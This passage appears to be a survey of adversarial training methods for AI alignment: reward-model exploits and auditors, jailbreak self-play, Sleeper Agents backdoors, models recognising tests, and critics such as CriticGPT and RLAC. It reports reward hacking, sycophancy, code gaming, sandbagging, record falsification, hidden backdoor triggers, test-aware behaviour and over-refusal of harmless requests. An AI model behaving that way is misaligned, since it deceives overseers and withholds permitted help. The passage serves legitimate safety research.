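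The formula also implies stopping once K reaches roughly log M, which is about 13 for 300,000 comparisons. Drift beyond that point cannot raise the ceiling, and it gives the generator more opportunity to exploit errors.

Aouad and colleagues tested the formula using a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of people, and trained much smaller reward models on its choices. They measured the highest true reward that best-of-n could reach with up to 8,192 answers per prompt. This reward grew about as slowly as predicted, but a formula with plain log M fit almost as well as one with its square root, and slightly better in some of the runs with noisy preferences. The experiments are good evidence that extra data brings quickly diminishing returns, but weaker evidence for the exact formula. The researchers also used no human preferences and did not train the generator.

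Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, show how the KL penalty and the reward model's errors interact. If training with a penalty of strength β works perfectly, the probability of each answer is proportional to

(its original probability) × e^(score/β)

If the reward model overrates an answer by 1 point, that answer's probability is therefore multiplied by e^(1/β) relative to an equally good answer with an accurate score. This factor is 2.7 when β is 1 and 55 when β is 0.25. Preference training does little to prevent such errors, because a reward model can rank every pair correctly and still get the sizes of the gaps between scores badly wrong. Monteiro Paes and colleagues suggest also recording how strongly people prefer one answer to another.

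They found that best-of-n comes close to the highest reward possible for a given KL divergence, while the common training algorithms fall well short. That is some reason to prefer best-of-n, although reaching the upper end of the reward-KL curve took almost 10,000 answers per prompt.

### Why averaging reward models is not enough

One remedy is to train several reward models and average their scores, in the hope that an answer one model overrates won't be overrated by the others. Monteiro Paes and colleagues proved that averaging n models shrinks the effect of independent errors in proportion to 1/√n, but averaging does not reduce an error that all the models share.

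Averaging several reward models reduces their independent errors but not the errors they share. Suppose each model makes independent errors of about 0.4 points, and all of them overrate a confident tone by 0.3. Averaging four models reduces the independent errors to about 0.2, and averaging sixteen reduces them to about 0.1. The error from confident tone stays at 0.3, which makes it the largest one left for the generator to exploit. Shared errors are likely in practice because the models in an ensemble often start from the same base model and learn from the same preferences.

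Disagreement between reward models can also be a sign that an answer is exploiting one of them. But this signal has the same limitation, since reward models that share an error will agree about the answer.

### Training one model to find exploits and another to detect them

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, add a second critic that does adapt, at least for a while. Their method, ARA, keeps the reward model frozen and trains two other models around it:

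1. A *Hacker* writes answers that the reward model will score highly. It loses reward when the second model finds an answer suspicious, and a KL penalty keeps it from producing gibberish.
2. An *Auditor* estimates the probability, A, that an answer is genuinely good. It is a small network that reads the reward model's internal activations, the numbers from which the reward model computes its score.
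3. Once this game is over, the researchers freeze the Auditor and train an ordinary generator. Its reward is the reward model's score multiplied by A², or by A³ for coding tasks.

In one test, A averaged 0.89 for good answers and 0.21 for exploitative ones. When scores are multiplied by A², a good answer with the average A keeps 79 percent of its score, and an exploitative answer with the average A keeps 4 percent.

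The Auditor needs examples of good answers and of exploits. The good examples are answers that people preferred and that passed a check against task-specific ground truth. The Hacker's outputs are harder to label, because a high-scoring answer may be good. ARA treats an answer as a likely exploit if it scores well above the one people preferred and if its activations differ from those of the rejected answer in an unusual direction. The first criterion accounts for most of the benefit. Removing the second raised the rate of cheating on coding tasks only from 18.4 to 21.7 percent.

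After a warm-up period, the Auditor trains only while the Hacker is fooling it, to keep the two players balanced. It also trains on a replay buffer of past exploits that it had trouble detecting, much as RARO's critic trains on the generator's old answers. Enlarging the buffer from 250 to 1,000 examples lowered the rate of cheating on coding tasks from 25 to 18.4 percent, but doubling it to 2,000 made almost no difference.

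The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B. Sycophancy here means giving up a correct answer when the user disagrees, and code gaming means passing the visible tests without properly solving the problem.

| Measure | Before RLHF | Ordinary RLHF | Ensemble | Retrained reward model | ARA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy (%) | 34.1 | 67.6 | 49.8 | 43.1 | 36.4 |
| Helpfulness score | 44.8 | 79.2 | 66.9 | 70.4 | 78.6 |
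| Answer length (tokens) | 142 | 341 | 219 | 184 | 157 |
| Code gaming (%) | 3.8 | 56.9 | 40.6 | 32.3 | 18.4 |
| Hidden tests passed (%) | 31.6 | 37.1 | 36.5 | 36.8 | 38.4 |

ARA removed nearly all the sycophancy that RLHF had added, with almost no loss of helpfulness. The ensemble removed about half of it and made the model much less helpful. A reward model retrained on the same Hacker outputs, but without an Auditor, achieved a large part of ARA's improvement, so much of ARA's value comes from having a model that searches for exploits.

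Beigi and colleagues attribute the rest to the Auditor's continuous supervision, in contrast to the one-time repair of retraining the reward model. This is not very convincing, because the Auditor is also frozen by the time the final generator trains. A likelier explanation is that the Auditor has a single narrow job, while a reward model has to combine everything that matters about an answer into one score. Among answers that the reward model scored highly, the good ones averaged 0.91 and the exploitative ones 0.89, so the score itself was almost useless for separating them. The Auditor separated them easily using the same model's activations. (The good answers in this test came from the same pool as the Auditor's training examples, which probably made it look better than it is.)

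Freezing the Auditor also brings back the original problem. The final generator, like the Hacker, earns more by raising A, and putting a monitor's score into the reward can teach a model to hide what the monitor looks for. The researchers expect the frozen Auditor to hold up because the Hacker was trying to evade it, while the final generator is under milder pressure. After training with ARA, the model still gamed 18.4 percent of coding tasks, almost five times the rate before RLHF.

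Reward hacking spread between tasks more readily than the ability to detect it. A Hacker trained only to game code also became more sycophantic, with its sycophancy rate rising from 36 to 59 percent, although nothing rewarded it for this. Auditors trained on either sycophancy or excessive length detected the other fairly well, but did little better than chance on code gaming. An Auditor trained on code gaming did similarly badly on the other two. An Auditor may therefore miss kinds of exploits that its Hacker never tried.

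ARA took about 72 hours on eight A40 GPUs, which is manageable for a research group working with models of this size. It also requires access to the reward model's activations and adds several settings to tune. It can't correct mistakes in the preferences. If people consistently prefer confident wrong answers, those answers are among the Auditor's candidates for good examples, and only the ground-truth check can remove them.

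### Reward models trained on manipulated text

Another approach is to make the reward model itself harder to fool. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* starts from the observation that adding typing errors, swapping words or inserting an unrelated sentence should never raise an answer's score. During training, the researchers made such changes to the answers and penalized the reward model by the square of any increase in score. They combined this with small disturbances to the model's internal representation of the text, chosen to cause as much error as possible.

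To test the result, they used an automated search to edit an answer people had rejected, for up to 512 rounds, stopping if it outscored the answer people had preferred. The search almost always succeeded against an ordinary reward model. The table shows how often it succeeded and the average number of rounds, with failed attempts counted as 512.

| Type of edit | Ordinary: success (%) | Ordinary: rounds | Adversarially trained: success (%) | Adversarially trained: rounds |
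|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple spelling and word changes | 93.3 | 98 | 62.7 | 276 |
| Swaps guided by the reward model's internals | 95.3 | 94 | 64.7 | 272 |
| Swaps proposed by another language model | 99.3 | 49 | 97.0 | 83 |

The training did not include the third type of swap, and the reward model still had almost no protection against it, although the search took longer. Across the scoring models in the study, including search engines' ranking models, protection against edited words often did not extend to inserted sentences, and vice versa.

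A search like this is an artificial opponent, however, and RLHF needs a reward model that holds up against a generator in training. When the reward models were used to train Llama models, the more robust ones gave a small but statistically significant advantage. Gemini 3 Flash judged the Llama models' answers to nearly 1,800 prompts. It preferred the answers from models trained with the more robust reward models in about 46 percent of comparisons and the other models' answers in 39 to 43 percent, with the rest tied.

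One version of the reward model, given especially strong adversarial training, fit held-out human preferences slightly worse than the ordinary reward model, but the generator trained with it produced answers that Gemini rated higher. A developer who chose between the two by their accuracy on a fixed set of comparisons would therefore have picked the wrong one. Training a generator against each candidate is a better test, but it takes much more compute.

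### Oversight leagues

Both of these methods eventually freeze the critic. The proposed *oversight league* would instead keep training the evaluator against a population of opponents for as long as the generator trains. It borrows from AlphaStar, which learned the video game StarCraft II by playing against a league of other agents, including its own past versions.

In an oversight league, the evaluator trains against the newest generator and, as with a replay buffer, a mixture of earlier ones. It would also train against simulated future generators, to avoid changes that the generator could easily counter. The generator, in turn, trains against current and past evaluators.

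The proposal assumes that a sufficiently capable generator can game any fixed evaluator, and that even a brief lead for the generator could be dangerous. The evaluator therefore gets training that the generator does not. For instance, developers could search for the input the evaluator rates highest, which will probably be something absurd, and then train the evaluator to reject it. ARA's replay buffer is a small-scale version of training against past opponents, and the benefit of a larger buffer is modest evidence for that part of the proposal.

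One objection is that evaluators may not fall into a simple order from weak to strong. An evaluator could catch one very capable generator by recognizing a quirk of that generator, even if almost any other generator could fool it. An evaluator's success against the generators in its league would then be weak evidence of how well it would do against a new one.

A more basic problem is that learning to reject the outputs of known generators need not bring the evaluator closer to what people want. The evaluator learns what is good from a fixed set of examples that people approved, and what is bad from a growing set of the generators' failures. Many different standards can fit both sets. Suppose all the approved answers are short and true, and all the failures are long and false. An evaluator that rewards brevity and one that rewards truth would both judge every example correctly. A generator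 may eventually produce answers that are short and false, but these would reveal the difference only if something other than the evaluator and the generators identifies them as false.

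## Attackers trained against defenders

When the opponent supplies hard inputs, researchers call it the *attacker* and the generator the *defender*. The attacker may be a person or a model.

Training against an attacker is meant to make rare, severe failures rarer. Ordinary training does little about them because it improves average performance. If a model gives a disastrous answer to one prompt in a million, a training run of 100,000 prompts has about a 10 percent chance of producing that answer at least once.

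A clean record is also weak evidence of safety, as Evan Hubinger explains in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (2019). Suppose a model has behaved acceptably on n training inputs and will face m similar inputs in deployment. If every failure rate seemed equally likely beforehand, the probability of at least one failure in deployment is

m / (n + m + 1)

That figure is about 50 percent when there are as many inputs in deployment as in training. Reducing it to 1 percent takes about 99 training inputs for every deployment input, but a popular model answers far more prompts than its developers could check. The formula also assumes that deployment inputs resemble training inputs, which is often false.

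### Worst-case training

Paul Christiano, one of the three researchers behind the 2018 debate proposal, had earlier described how an adversary could help. His *Learning with catastrophes* (2016) defines a catastrophe as an event so bad that we are unwilling to let it happen even once. During training, a judge can look at any record of what an agent observed and did and decide whether it was catastrophic, but in deployment there is no time to consult the judge. Because the judge can also assess invented situations, training can start before the agent acts in the real world.

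With unlimited computing power, developers could run the agent in every possible environment, penalize each catastrophe and repeat until none were left. There are far too many environments for that, so Christiano replaces the search with an adversary that plays the part of the environment:

1. The agent and the adversary take turns, producing a record of an episode.
2. If the judge finds the record catastrophic, the agent receives −1, the adversary receives +1, and the count of games starts again from zero.
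3. Otherwise the adversary receives −1 and they play again.
4. Once the adversary has failed a set number of times in a row, the agent moves on to a real episode.

The hope is that if the adversary can't make the agent cause a catastrophe, nothing in the real world will either. Christiano did not expect this method to work on its own. It needs an adversary that finds every important kind of failure, and a judge more competent than the agent, since a capable agent might do something catastrophic that looks harmless to a person.

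Even a very good adversary can't find some failures, because nobody can construct the inputs that trigger them. Hubinger borrows Christiano's example of a model that misbehaves only when its input contains the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody had factored at the time. The model would pass every test, since the adversary would have to factor the number first. But somebody might publish the factors later, and the model could recognize them with a single multiplication. The current date is a more ordinary trigger.

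*Relaxed adversarial training*, which Christiano proposed and Hubinger developed, makes the adversary's job easier. The adversary only has to describe a situation, such as "the input contains the factors of RSA-2048", and an overseer works out the penalty:

penalty = P(the situation arises in deployment) × P(the model behaves unacceptably if it does)

The first factor stops the adversary from winning with absurd descriptions. The description "an input that makes the model want to kill everyone" guarantees bad behavior, but a safe model has almost no chance of meeting such an input. "Unacceptable" is narrower than "bad". Honest mistakes and doing nothing useful are both acceptable, so a model could in principle be acceptable on every input without being good at everything.

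The second factor is harder to estimate because the overseer has to do it without running the model on the input. Hubinger's overseer therefore needs tools for looking inside the model. The overseer is also a strengthened version of the same model, so if the model is misaligned, the overseer may be too.

The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* describes attempts to estimate the probability of rare catastrophic behavior from a model's internals. Suppose a model acts catastrophically only when 20 internal features are active together, and each is active on 1 percent of inputs. If the features are independent, the probability is 0.01²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰, which is far too small to measure by ordinary random sampling. Real features are rarely so independent, and in experiments up to that point, the center's methods had not outperformed importance sampling, a standard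 technique that samples rare events more often and then corrects for the oversampling.

### The injury classifier

Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, tried unrelaxed adversarial training on a small problem. A language model read three sentences of a story and wrote a fourth, which was not allowed to introduce an injury to any character. The defender, a separate classifier with 304 million parameters, estimated the probability that a sentence introduced an injury and blocked the sentence if the estimate was too high. Failing to block a sentence that introduced an injury counted as a catastrophe.

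Researchers at the nonprofit Redwood Research attacked the classifier in three rounds and trained a new one after each. Contractors first wrote 1,492 examples by hand. GPT-3 then paraphrased these into another 12,514. Finally, contractors produced 4,904 more with a tool that suggested edits. Each new batch replaced an equal number of ordinary examples, so any improvement came from the kind of data, not the amount.

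After all three rounds, contractors needed 26 minutes to find a failure with the tool, up from 13, and 44 minutes without it, up from 20. Performance on ordinary stories did not measurably change. In a random test set of about 100,000 passages, 2,447 contained injuries, and every version of the classifier missed two or three of them, including the version with no adversarial training. Most of that reliability came from a very strict threshold. The final classifier blocked any passage it rated more than 0.18 percent likely to contain an injury, which meant rejecting about a quarter of the harmless passages. Readers liked the filtered stories about as much as the unfiltered ones, but a filter this strict would be less acceptable in, say, a medical assistant.

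The researchers had hoped to eliminate failures, so doubling the attack time was a modest result, and they later said that their first public account had been too positive. In about 40 minutes, one of them still found a blatantly violent example that the classifier missed. They partly blamed their instructions, which told contractors to push the classifier's score as low as possible while keeping an injury in the text. This led contractors to write borderline cases, so the classifier was trained on few of the worst ones. The researchers also updated it only once during the final round, which let contractors reuse a trick that worked.

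The researchers also suspected that the classifier had partly learned to spot telltale signs of the contractors' writing, without becoming more reliable on other text. Updating the classifier more often might have helped, because examples with those signs would have stopped fooling it and the contractors would have had to write more natural ones.

### Training both sides at once

If updates are frequent enough, attacker and defender learn at the same time. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) does this with a single model in both roles, as does *Be Your Own Red Teamer*. The model first acts as the attacker, rewriting a harmful request to look innocent or a harmless one to look suspicious, and then responds as the defender. A judge model decides whether the request was harmful, whether the response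 was, and whether the defender refused. The defender is rewarded for refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, and the attacker receives the opposite reward. Without the harmless requests, the defender could win by refusing everything.

Liu and colleagues proved that in an idealized version of this game, the defender at equilibrium responds safely to every possible prompt. The defender can always refuse, which scores zero, so its average reward at equilibrium is at least zero. If any prompt led to a negative score, the attacker would use it every time and the average would be negative, so no such prompt exists. But "safely" means only that the reward model does not score the response as harmful, and real training may never reach the equilibrium.

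Training both the attacker and the defender produced more varied attacks. When the attacker trained against a fixed defender, 86 percent of its attacks relied on one tactic, much like mode collapse in a GAN. When both trained through self-play, no tactic accounted for more than 30 percent.

The benefit to the defender was less uniform. Before training, Qwen2.5-14B gave harmful responses to 74 percent of the attacks in WildJailbreak, a standard collection. Training on a fixed set of attacks reduced this to 51 percent, and self-play reduced it to 37 percent. On DAN, another collection, the two methods did equally well. Self-play only reduced the success rate of an automated attacker that plans over several turns of conversation from 76 percent to 66 percent.

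These numbers are of little value unless the model also stays useful. Liu and colleagues compared their method with latent adversarial training, which disturbs a model's internal activations instead of its prompts. Latent adversarial training eliminated nearly all harmful responses from Llama-3.1-8B, but it also reduced the share of harmless requests that the model answered on one test from 92.4 to 0.4 percent.

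### Why AdvGame is not zero-sum

In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) dropped both the shared model and the zero-sum payoff. Their method, AdvGame, trains the attacker and defender as two separate models because, they argue, being able to write good attacks makes a model unsafe as a defender.

AdvGame avoids a zero-sum game because the attacker could win too easily. It would win whenever the defender did badly, so it could just get the defender to produce gibberish, which is neither a helpful answer nor a good refusal. The defender would learn little about harmful requests. AdvGame instead gives the attacker a goal of its own, so gibberish helps neither player. When the request is harmful, the defender's goal is to steer toward safe, related information, and the attacker's is to get full compliance. When the request is harmless, the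 defender's goal is to comply, and the attacker's is to make it steer away.

Paulus and colleagues also rejected point scores, because judge models score inconsistently and a generator can exploit the errors. To train the defender, their judge compares two responses to the same attack and picks the better one. To train the attacker, it compares two attacks together with the responses they drew. Training then makes the winner of each pair more likely relative to the loser.

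The table gives their results for Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The first three rows show the percentage of attacks that drew a harmful response, so lower is better. In the other rows, higher is better. "Self-play" is Liu and colleagues' method.

| Measure | Qwen: before | Qwen: self-play | Qwen: AdvGame | Llama: before | Llama: self-play | Llama: AdvGame |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench attacks | 31.6 | 16.8 | 4.7 | 25.0 | 14.9 | 7.4 |
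| WildJailbreak attacks | 69.6 | 41.1 | 8.5 | 58.6 | 11.5 | 6.4 |
| DAN attacks | 36.3 | 36.3 | 10.3 | 49.3 | 32.3 | 42.0 |
| Harmless WildJailbreak requests answered (%) | 100.0 | 98.4 | 94.4 | 98.8 | 72.8 | 69.9 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 71.8 | 71.9 | 71.8 | 69.3 | 64.8 | 69.1 |
| Answer quality (Arena-Hard) | 55.5 | 52.2 | 61.3 | 33.6 | 13.6 | 41.0 |

For Qwen this is a large gain in safety at little cost. Llama also kept its general abilities, but it stopped answering almost a third of the harmless requests that were phrased like attacks. (The comparison may be unkind to self-play. Paulus and colleagues trained the self-play version of Llama themselves, and Liu and colleagues reported that theirs answered 94 percent of such requests.)

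The Qwen defender also resisted most attempts by attackers that adapted to it. Two automated attackers that write readable prompts succeeded 45 and 49 percent of the time against the original model, and 7 and 10 percent after AdvGame. AdvGame trained only on readable attacks, and a third attacker, which produces unreadable text, still succeeded 25 percent of the time.

To see how much of this came from having an attacker that learns, Paulus and colleagues changed one part of the Qwen setup at a time and measured how often attacks succeeded.

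| Version | HarmBench (%) | WildJailbreak (%) | DAN (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 4.7 | 8.5 | 10.3 |
| Attacker stops improving | 5.1 | 16.6 | 15.0 |
| Judge scores each response separately | 14.1 | 30.8 | 20.7 |
| Latest models write the training examples | 19.9 | 49.5 | 25.0 |

In the full method, a running average of each model's recent versions generates the training examples, which stabilizes joint training that might otherwise cycle, as it often does. Removing that average hurt results the most, followed by replacing the pairwise judge with separate scores. The learning attacker clearly helped on WildJailbreak but made almost no difference on HarmBench. Separate scores produced better-looking reward curves than the full method, but a less safe model.

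### Learning to recognize tests

A defender can survive attacks by learning what attacks look like. Llama may have partly done this, which would explain its refusals of harmless requests. A more worrying possibility is that a model keeps a harmful tendency but hides it whenever its input looks like a test. Hubinger raised this possibility in 2019. The 2024 paper *Sleeper Agents* found that adversarial training could teach a model with a deliberately planted bad behavior to recognize its trigger more precisely, which hid the behavior instead of removing it.

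Researchers have since found that a model can learn to recognize tests without being deliberately trained to do so. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, published by OpenAI in March 2026, Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya examined a stage of the company's o3 training that was meant to improve capabilities and came before any safety training. Over that stage, the share of alignment tests that the model identified as such in its written reasoning rose from 2 to 20.6 percent, although none of the training tasks were alignment tests. A defender may therefore have learned to spot tests before its first attack.

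A model's recognition that it is being tested can also affect its behavior. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that when Anthropic's researchers suppressed the internal features the model used to represent a situation as artificial, its misbehavior increased in some cases. Even then, the model behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models. This is evidence that tests can make a model look better behaved than it is, but not that the model was secretly hostile. The experiment did not examine whether adversarial training makes the problem worse.

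One response is to make attacks indistinguishable from ordinary use, so that a model can't behave well only when it is attacked. Better attackers would help with this, though not against a trigger like the factors of RSA-2048, which they can't compute. The Alignment Research Center hopes instead to use methods that estimate very small probabilities, if they can be made to work. A model that is only pretending to be safe will occasionally mistake real use for a test or a test for real use, so it should have a higher probability of catastrophe than an honest model even if no attacker ever catches it, and these methods might detect the difference.

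Developers could also penalize a model for reasoning about tests, but OpenAI warns that this may just teach it to hide such reasoning. One of the company's tests gives the model a reason to falsify records. Between the end of capabilities training and o3's release, the share of runs in which the model reasoned about being graded or watched fell from 54.9 to 2.7 percent, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2 to 0.7 percent. The model may have learned to act well for the right reasons, or it may still act well because it suspects a test and no longer write that down. On another test, where a high score would block the model's deployment, both measures rose, and deliberate underperformance and other misaligned actions went from 1.7 to 10.8 percent.

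## Critics that write objections

Some critics write down what is wrong with an answer the generator has already given, unlike an attacker, which looks for a new prompt on which the generator fails. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) gives an example from programming. A user asked for a Python function that opens files only inside the folder "/safedir", and ChatGPT wrote one that checks whether the file's path starts with "/safedir". The critic objected that a folder with a similar name would also pass, which anyone can confirm by trying a path such as "/safedir-old/passwords".

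If the critic had only given the program a score of 0.3, the reader would still have to find the bug. An objection narrows the search to one claim, and checking a claim is often much easier than coming up with it. Because the reader can check the claim, a critic can be useful even if nobody trusts it, but it can only help with flaws it can put into words.

### What a model recognizes but cannot explain

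Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, measured how much a model recognizes without being able to explain it. They trained language models at OpenAI both to answer questions and to criticize answers, and then compared three abilities by their effect on answer quality:

- Generating. The model writes one answer. G is the average quality of such answers.
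- Recognizing. The model writes two answers and estimates how likely each is to contain a flaw. D is the average quality of the answer it considers less likely to be flawed.
- Explaining. The model writes two answers and a criticism of each, and people judge whether each criticism is valid and how serious it is. C is the average quality of the answer that comes off better.

In a hypothetical case, 40 percent of single answers are flawless, and this rises to 52 percent with recognition (D) and 46 percent with explanation (C). The 6-point difference between D and C reflects flaws that the model detects but does not describe in a way that people can use.

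The main task was to summarize one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting. On this task, the model's own estimates (D) separated good answers from bad ones better than its criticisms did (C), and the gap did not shrink as models got larger. D was also higher for a logic puzzle, but C was higher for addition and for a set of exam questions. C can be higher partly because people throw out invalid criticisms, so the model can raise objections it is unsure of. D can benefit from cues such as writing style, which suggest that an answer is flawed without pointing to a particular flaw.

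These models are old, and the size of the gap may be quite different in current ones. But in any training that relies on written objections, the generator loses reward only for flaws that the critic can describe, so it may keep flaws that the critic recognizes but can't explain.

### Helping people find flaws

In the same project, people reviewed summaries and listed as many flaws as they could, either alone or with eight criticisms from a model to choose from. Those with help listed about 50 percent more flaws in roughly the same time. They could have been accepting bad criticisms, so Saunders and colleagues also had people write misleading summaries, each with a deliberate, hard-to-spot flaw. Reviewers found this flaw 27 percent of the time alone and 45 percent of the time with help. The writers of these summaries judged 73 percent of the unassisted criticisms and 71 percent of the assisted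 ones to be valid.

The 2022 critic learned by imitating criticisms that people had written. McAleese and colleagues instead used RLHF to train CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that reviews code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and described each bug. They then ranked several critiques of the altered code to provide the preference data. Because the contractors knew about at least one real bug in each program, they could more easily tell critiques that had found something from those that only sounded good. Without the inserted bugs, raters agreed less often and the resulting critics were much worse.

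CriticGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than experienced contractors did, although the contractors spent a median of about 50 minutes on each program. On bugs that ChatGPT had made itself, raters preferred the model's critiques to human ones 63 percent of the time. But the models also reported bugs that did not exist and raised trivial complaints much more often than people did.

Real and invented bugs tended to rise together, since a longer list of complaints is more likely to include both. To control this, the researchers generated 28 candidate critiques for each program and chose the one with the highest value of

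reward model's score + λ × number of passages criticized

A larger λ favors longer critiques, which miss fewer real bugs but contain more invented ones. The researchers did not know which balance would be best for training a generator. Contractors who edited CriticGPT's critiques did better than CriticGPT alone at any setting of λ. They often deleted comments, and the edited critiques were about as thorough as the model's but contained fewer invented bugs.

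CriticGPT also reviewed ChatGPT training data that a contractor had rated flawless, most of which was not code. When it reported a problem, a second contractor reviewed the answer and the critique, and in 24 percent of these cases found a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. Without critiques, second contractors gave similarly low ratings to 6 percent of "flawless" answers. This comparison overstates the critic's benefit, because the 24 percent covers only answers in which CriticGPT had reported a problem. The project did not train a generator on the improved ratings.

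### RLAC

People are too slow and expensive to check every objection in a long training run. RLAC (reinforcement learning with adversarial critic), which first appeared in November 2025, uses an automatic validator instead and trains the generator and the critic against each other. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RLAC*, start from the requirement that a good answer meet every criterion that applies to it. A biography should contain no false claims, for example, and a program should work on every valid input. If R(s, a, c) is 1 when answer a to prompt s meets criterion c and 0 when it does not, then

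R for all criteria together = min over c of R(s, a, c)

For a biography with nineteen true claims and one false one, this minimum is 0, while the average is 0.95. The advantage of a minimum is that a single check can settle it, as long as someone knows which criterion to check. A program may have infinitely many possible inputs, so RLAC trains a critic to name the criterion that the answer is most likely to fail:

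max over generator, min over critic: E[R(s, a, c)]

With a perfect critic, this has the same solution as checking every criterion. The validator decides the rewards.

| What the validator finds | Critic's reward | Generator's reward |
|---|---|---|
| The answer has the fault that the critic named | 1 | 0 |
| The part that the critic named is correct | 0 | 1 |
| The answer does not contain what the critic objected to | 0 | 1 |

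Each round of training has five steps:

1. The generator writes several answers to each prompt (ten biographies or eight programs).
2. The critic names one likely fault in each answer, and the validator checks it.
3. Training makes answers that passed more likely relative to answers to the same prompt that failed.
4. The critic writes several objections to each answer (four for a biography, two for a program). After the validator has checked them, training makes the confirmed objections more likely relative to the rejected ones.
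5. The updated models become the reference models for the next round.

Steps 3 and 4 use a direct preference method called DPO. For each pair it minimizes

loss = −log σ(β(log u − log v)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x)

Here u is the generator's probability of producing the preferred text divided by the last reference model's, v is the same ratio for the other text, and β sets how sensitive the loss is to changes in these ratios. Each pair needs one biography that passes and one that fails, so if all ten biographies of a person pass or all ten fail, the generator learns nothing from them in that round.

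### One error among twenty facts

Suppose a biography states 20 facts and one is false. A validator that checks one fact at random finds the false one 5 percent of the time. The flawed biography therefore scores 0.95 on average, while a flawless version scores 1, and only 5 comparisons in 100 show that the flawless version is better. If a skilled critic picks out the false fact 80 percent of the time, the flawed biography scores 0.2 on average, and 80 comparisons in 100 show the difference. A validator choosing facts at random would have to check 16 of the 20 to do as well.

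Real validators make mistakes. Let q be the probability that the critic names a real fault when there is one, t the probability that the validator confirms a real fault, and f the probability that it confirms an invented one. A flawless answer loses f on average, because the critic always objects to something. A flawed answer loses qt + (1 − q)f. The difference in reward between them is

q × (t − f)

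With q = 0.8, t = 0.95 and f = 0.05, the difference is 0.72. Training the critic is meant to raise q. But if the validator is equally likely to confirm real and invented faults, the difference is zero no matter how skilled the critic is.

The biography validator works in two stages to keep f low. The critic must give a sentence number and state the false claim in at most eight words. The validator first confirms that the sentence makes this claim, so the critic can't win by inventing a false one. It then checks the claim against Wikipedia. For code, the critic supplies an input but not the expected output. The validator runs the generator's program and a reference program on that input and compares the results. A language model wrote the reference programs, which were kept only if they did well on the dataset's original tests, so some may be wrong on unusual inputs.

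### What RLAC achieved

The table shows results for eight-sentence biographies that Qwen3-8B wrote of 50 people who were not in the training data. The factual score is the share of claims that Wikipedia supports.

| Method | True claims | False claims | Factual score | Checks in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 22.5 | 12.0 | 0.653 | none |
| Reward model, no checking | 23.3 | 8.9 | 0.723 | none |
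| Checking every claim | 25.1 | 3.8 | 0.867 | 438,949 |
| RLAC | 24.3 | 3.0 | 0.889 | 76,800 |

RLAC scored slightly higher than checking every claim and needed 5.7 times fewer checks. Its biographies contained about one fewer true claim and one fewer false claim, so the quality is similar and the main benefit is needing fewer checks. For four-sentence biographies, it needed 4.4 times fewer. The reduction grows with length because exhaustive checking has to cover every added claim, while the critic writes the same number of objections.

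At first the critic was bad at finding errors, and the factual score fell from 0.653 to 0.641 before rising. The same automatic fact-checker served as the validator and produced the final scores, so if the generator learned to exploit the checker's mistakes, the table would not show it. The same limitation applies to the method that checks every claim.

The gains on code were smaller. Averaged over several programming benchmarks, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct scored 55.1 before training, 55.9 after training on the dataset's own tests and 56.6 after RLAC. But RLAC used 2,000 problems instead of about 22,000, and ran about 192,000 tests instead of 7.86 million.

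The preprint version, *RLAC* (2025), also compares a frozen critic, which stops learning, with one that keeps training. On code, the share of the frozen critic's tests that exposed a real error fell from 42.3 to 33.9 percent in three rounds, as it began to repeat minor variations of its earlier tests. The trained critic's share stayed above 39 percent. The generator solved 93.3 percent of HumanEval, a standard set of 164 programming problems, with the trained critic and 92.1 percent with the frozen one. Because that difference is only two problems, the decline in the frozen critic's success rate is stronger evidence that continued training helps.

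On biographies, with the smaller Qwen3-4B, the frozen critic led to a slightly higher factual score than the trained critic, 0.825 against 0.817. The researchers call this superficial because the generator made fewer claims, with 17.8 true and 3.8 false ones per biography, compared with 21.6 true and 4.8 false ones with the trained critic. About four in five of the additional claims were true, but someone who wants as few errors as possible might prefer the shorter biographies.

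Requiring every claim to be true encourages this kind of caution. If each claim has a 96 percent chance of being true, a biography with 20 claims is entirely true 44 percent of the time, and one with 10 claims 66 percent of the time. RLAC fixes the number of sentences, which limits the problem but doesn't remove it, because a sentence can still be vague.

The critic also cannot object to omissions, because it has to name a false claim. A biography of Einstein that never mentions relativity could therefore pass. In Saunders and colleagues' summarization experiments, most of the model's criticisms concerned missing content, which suggests that a validator limited to false claims excludes a large category of useful objections.

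### Objections that nobody can check

When *RLAC* replaced the validator's verdicts on biographies with random ones, the factual score ended at 0.607, slightly lower than the 0.619 before training. Random verdicts are the case where t equals f. Vague objections have much the same effect. If a critic writes that an argument "lacks rigor", the judge has no specific claim to test and has to rely on a general impression of the answer.

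A judge that can be persuaded is a more serious problem, because training teaches the critic which invented objections work. Suppose a judge accepts 30 percent of invented objections to correct answers. A critic that earns 1 whenever the judge rejects an answer then earns an average of 0.3 for inventing a fault in a correct answer and close to nothing for approving the answer. As the critic finds more persuasive objections, f rises and the generator's reward becomes less informative. RLAC's critic also gains nothing by approving a correct answer, but a reliable validator rejects the faults it invents, so they don't affect the generator's reward.

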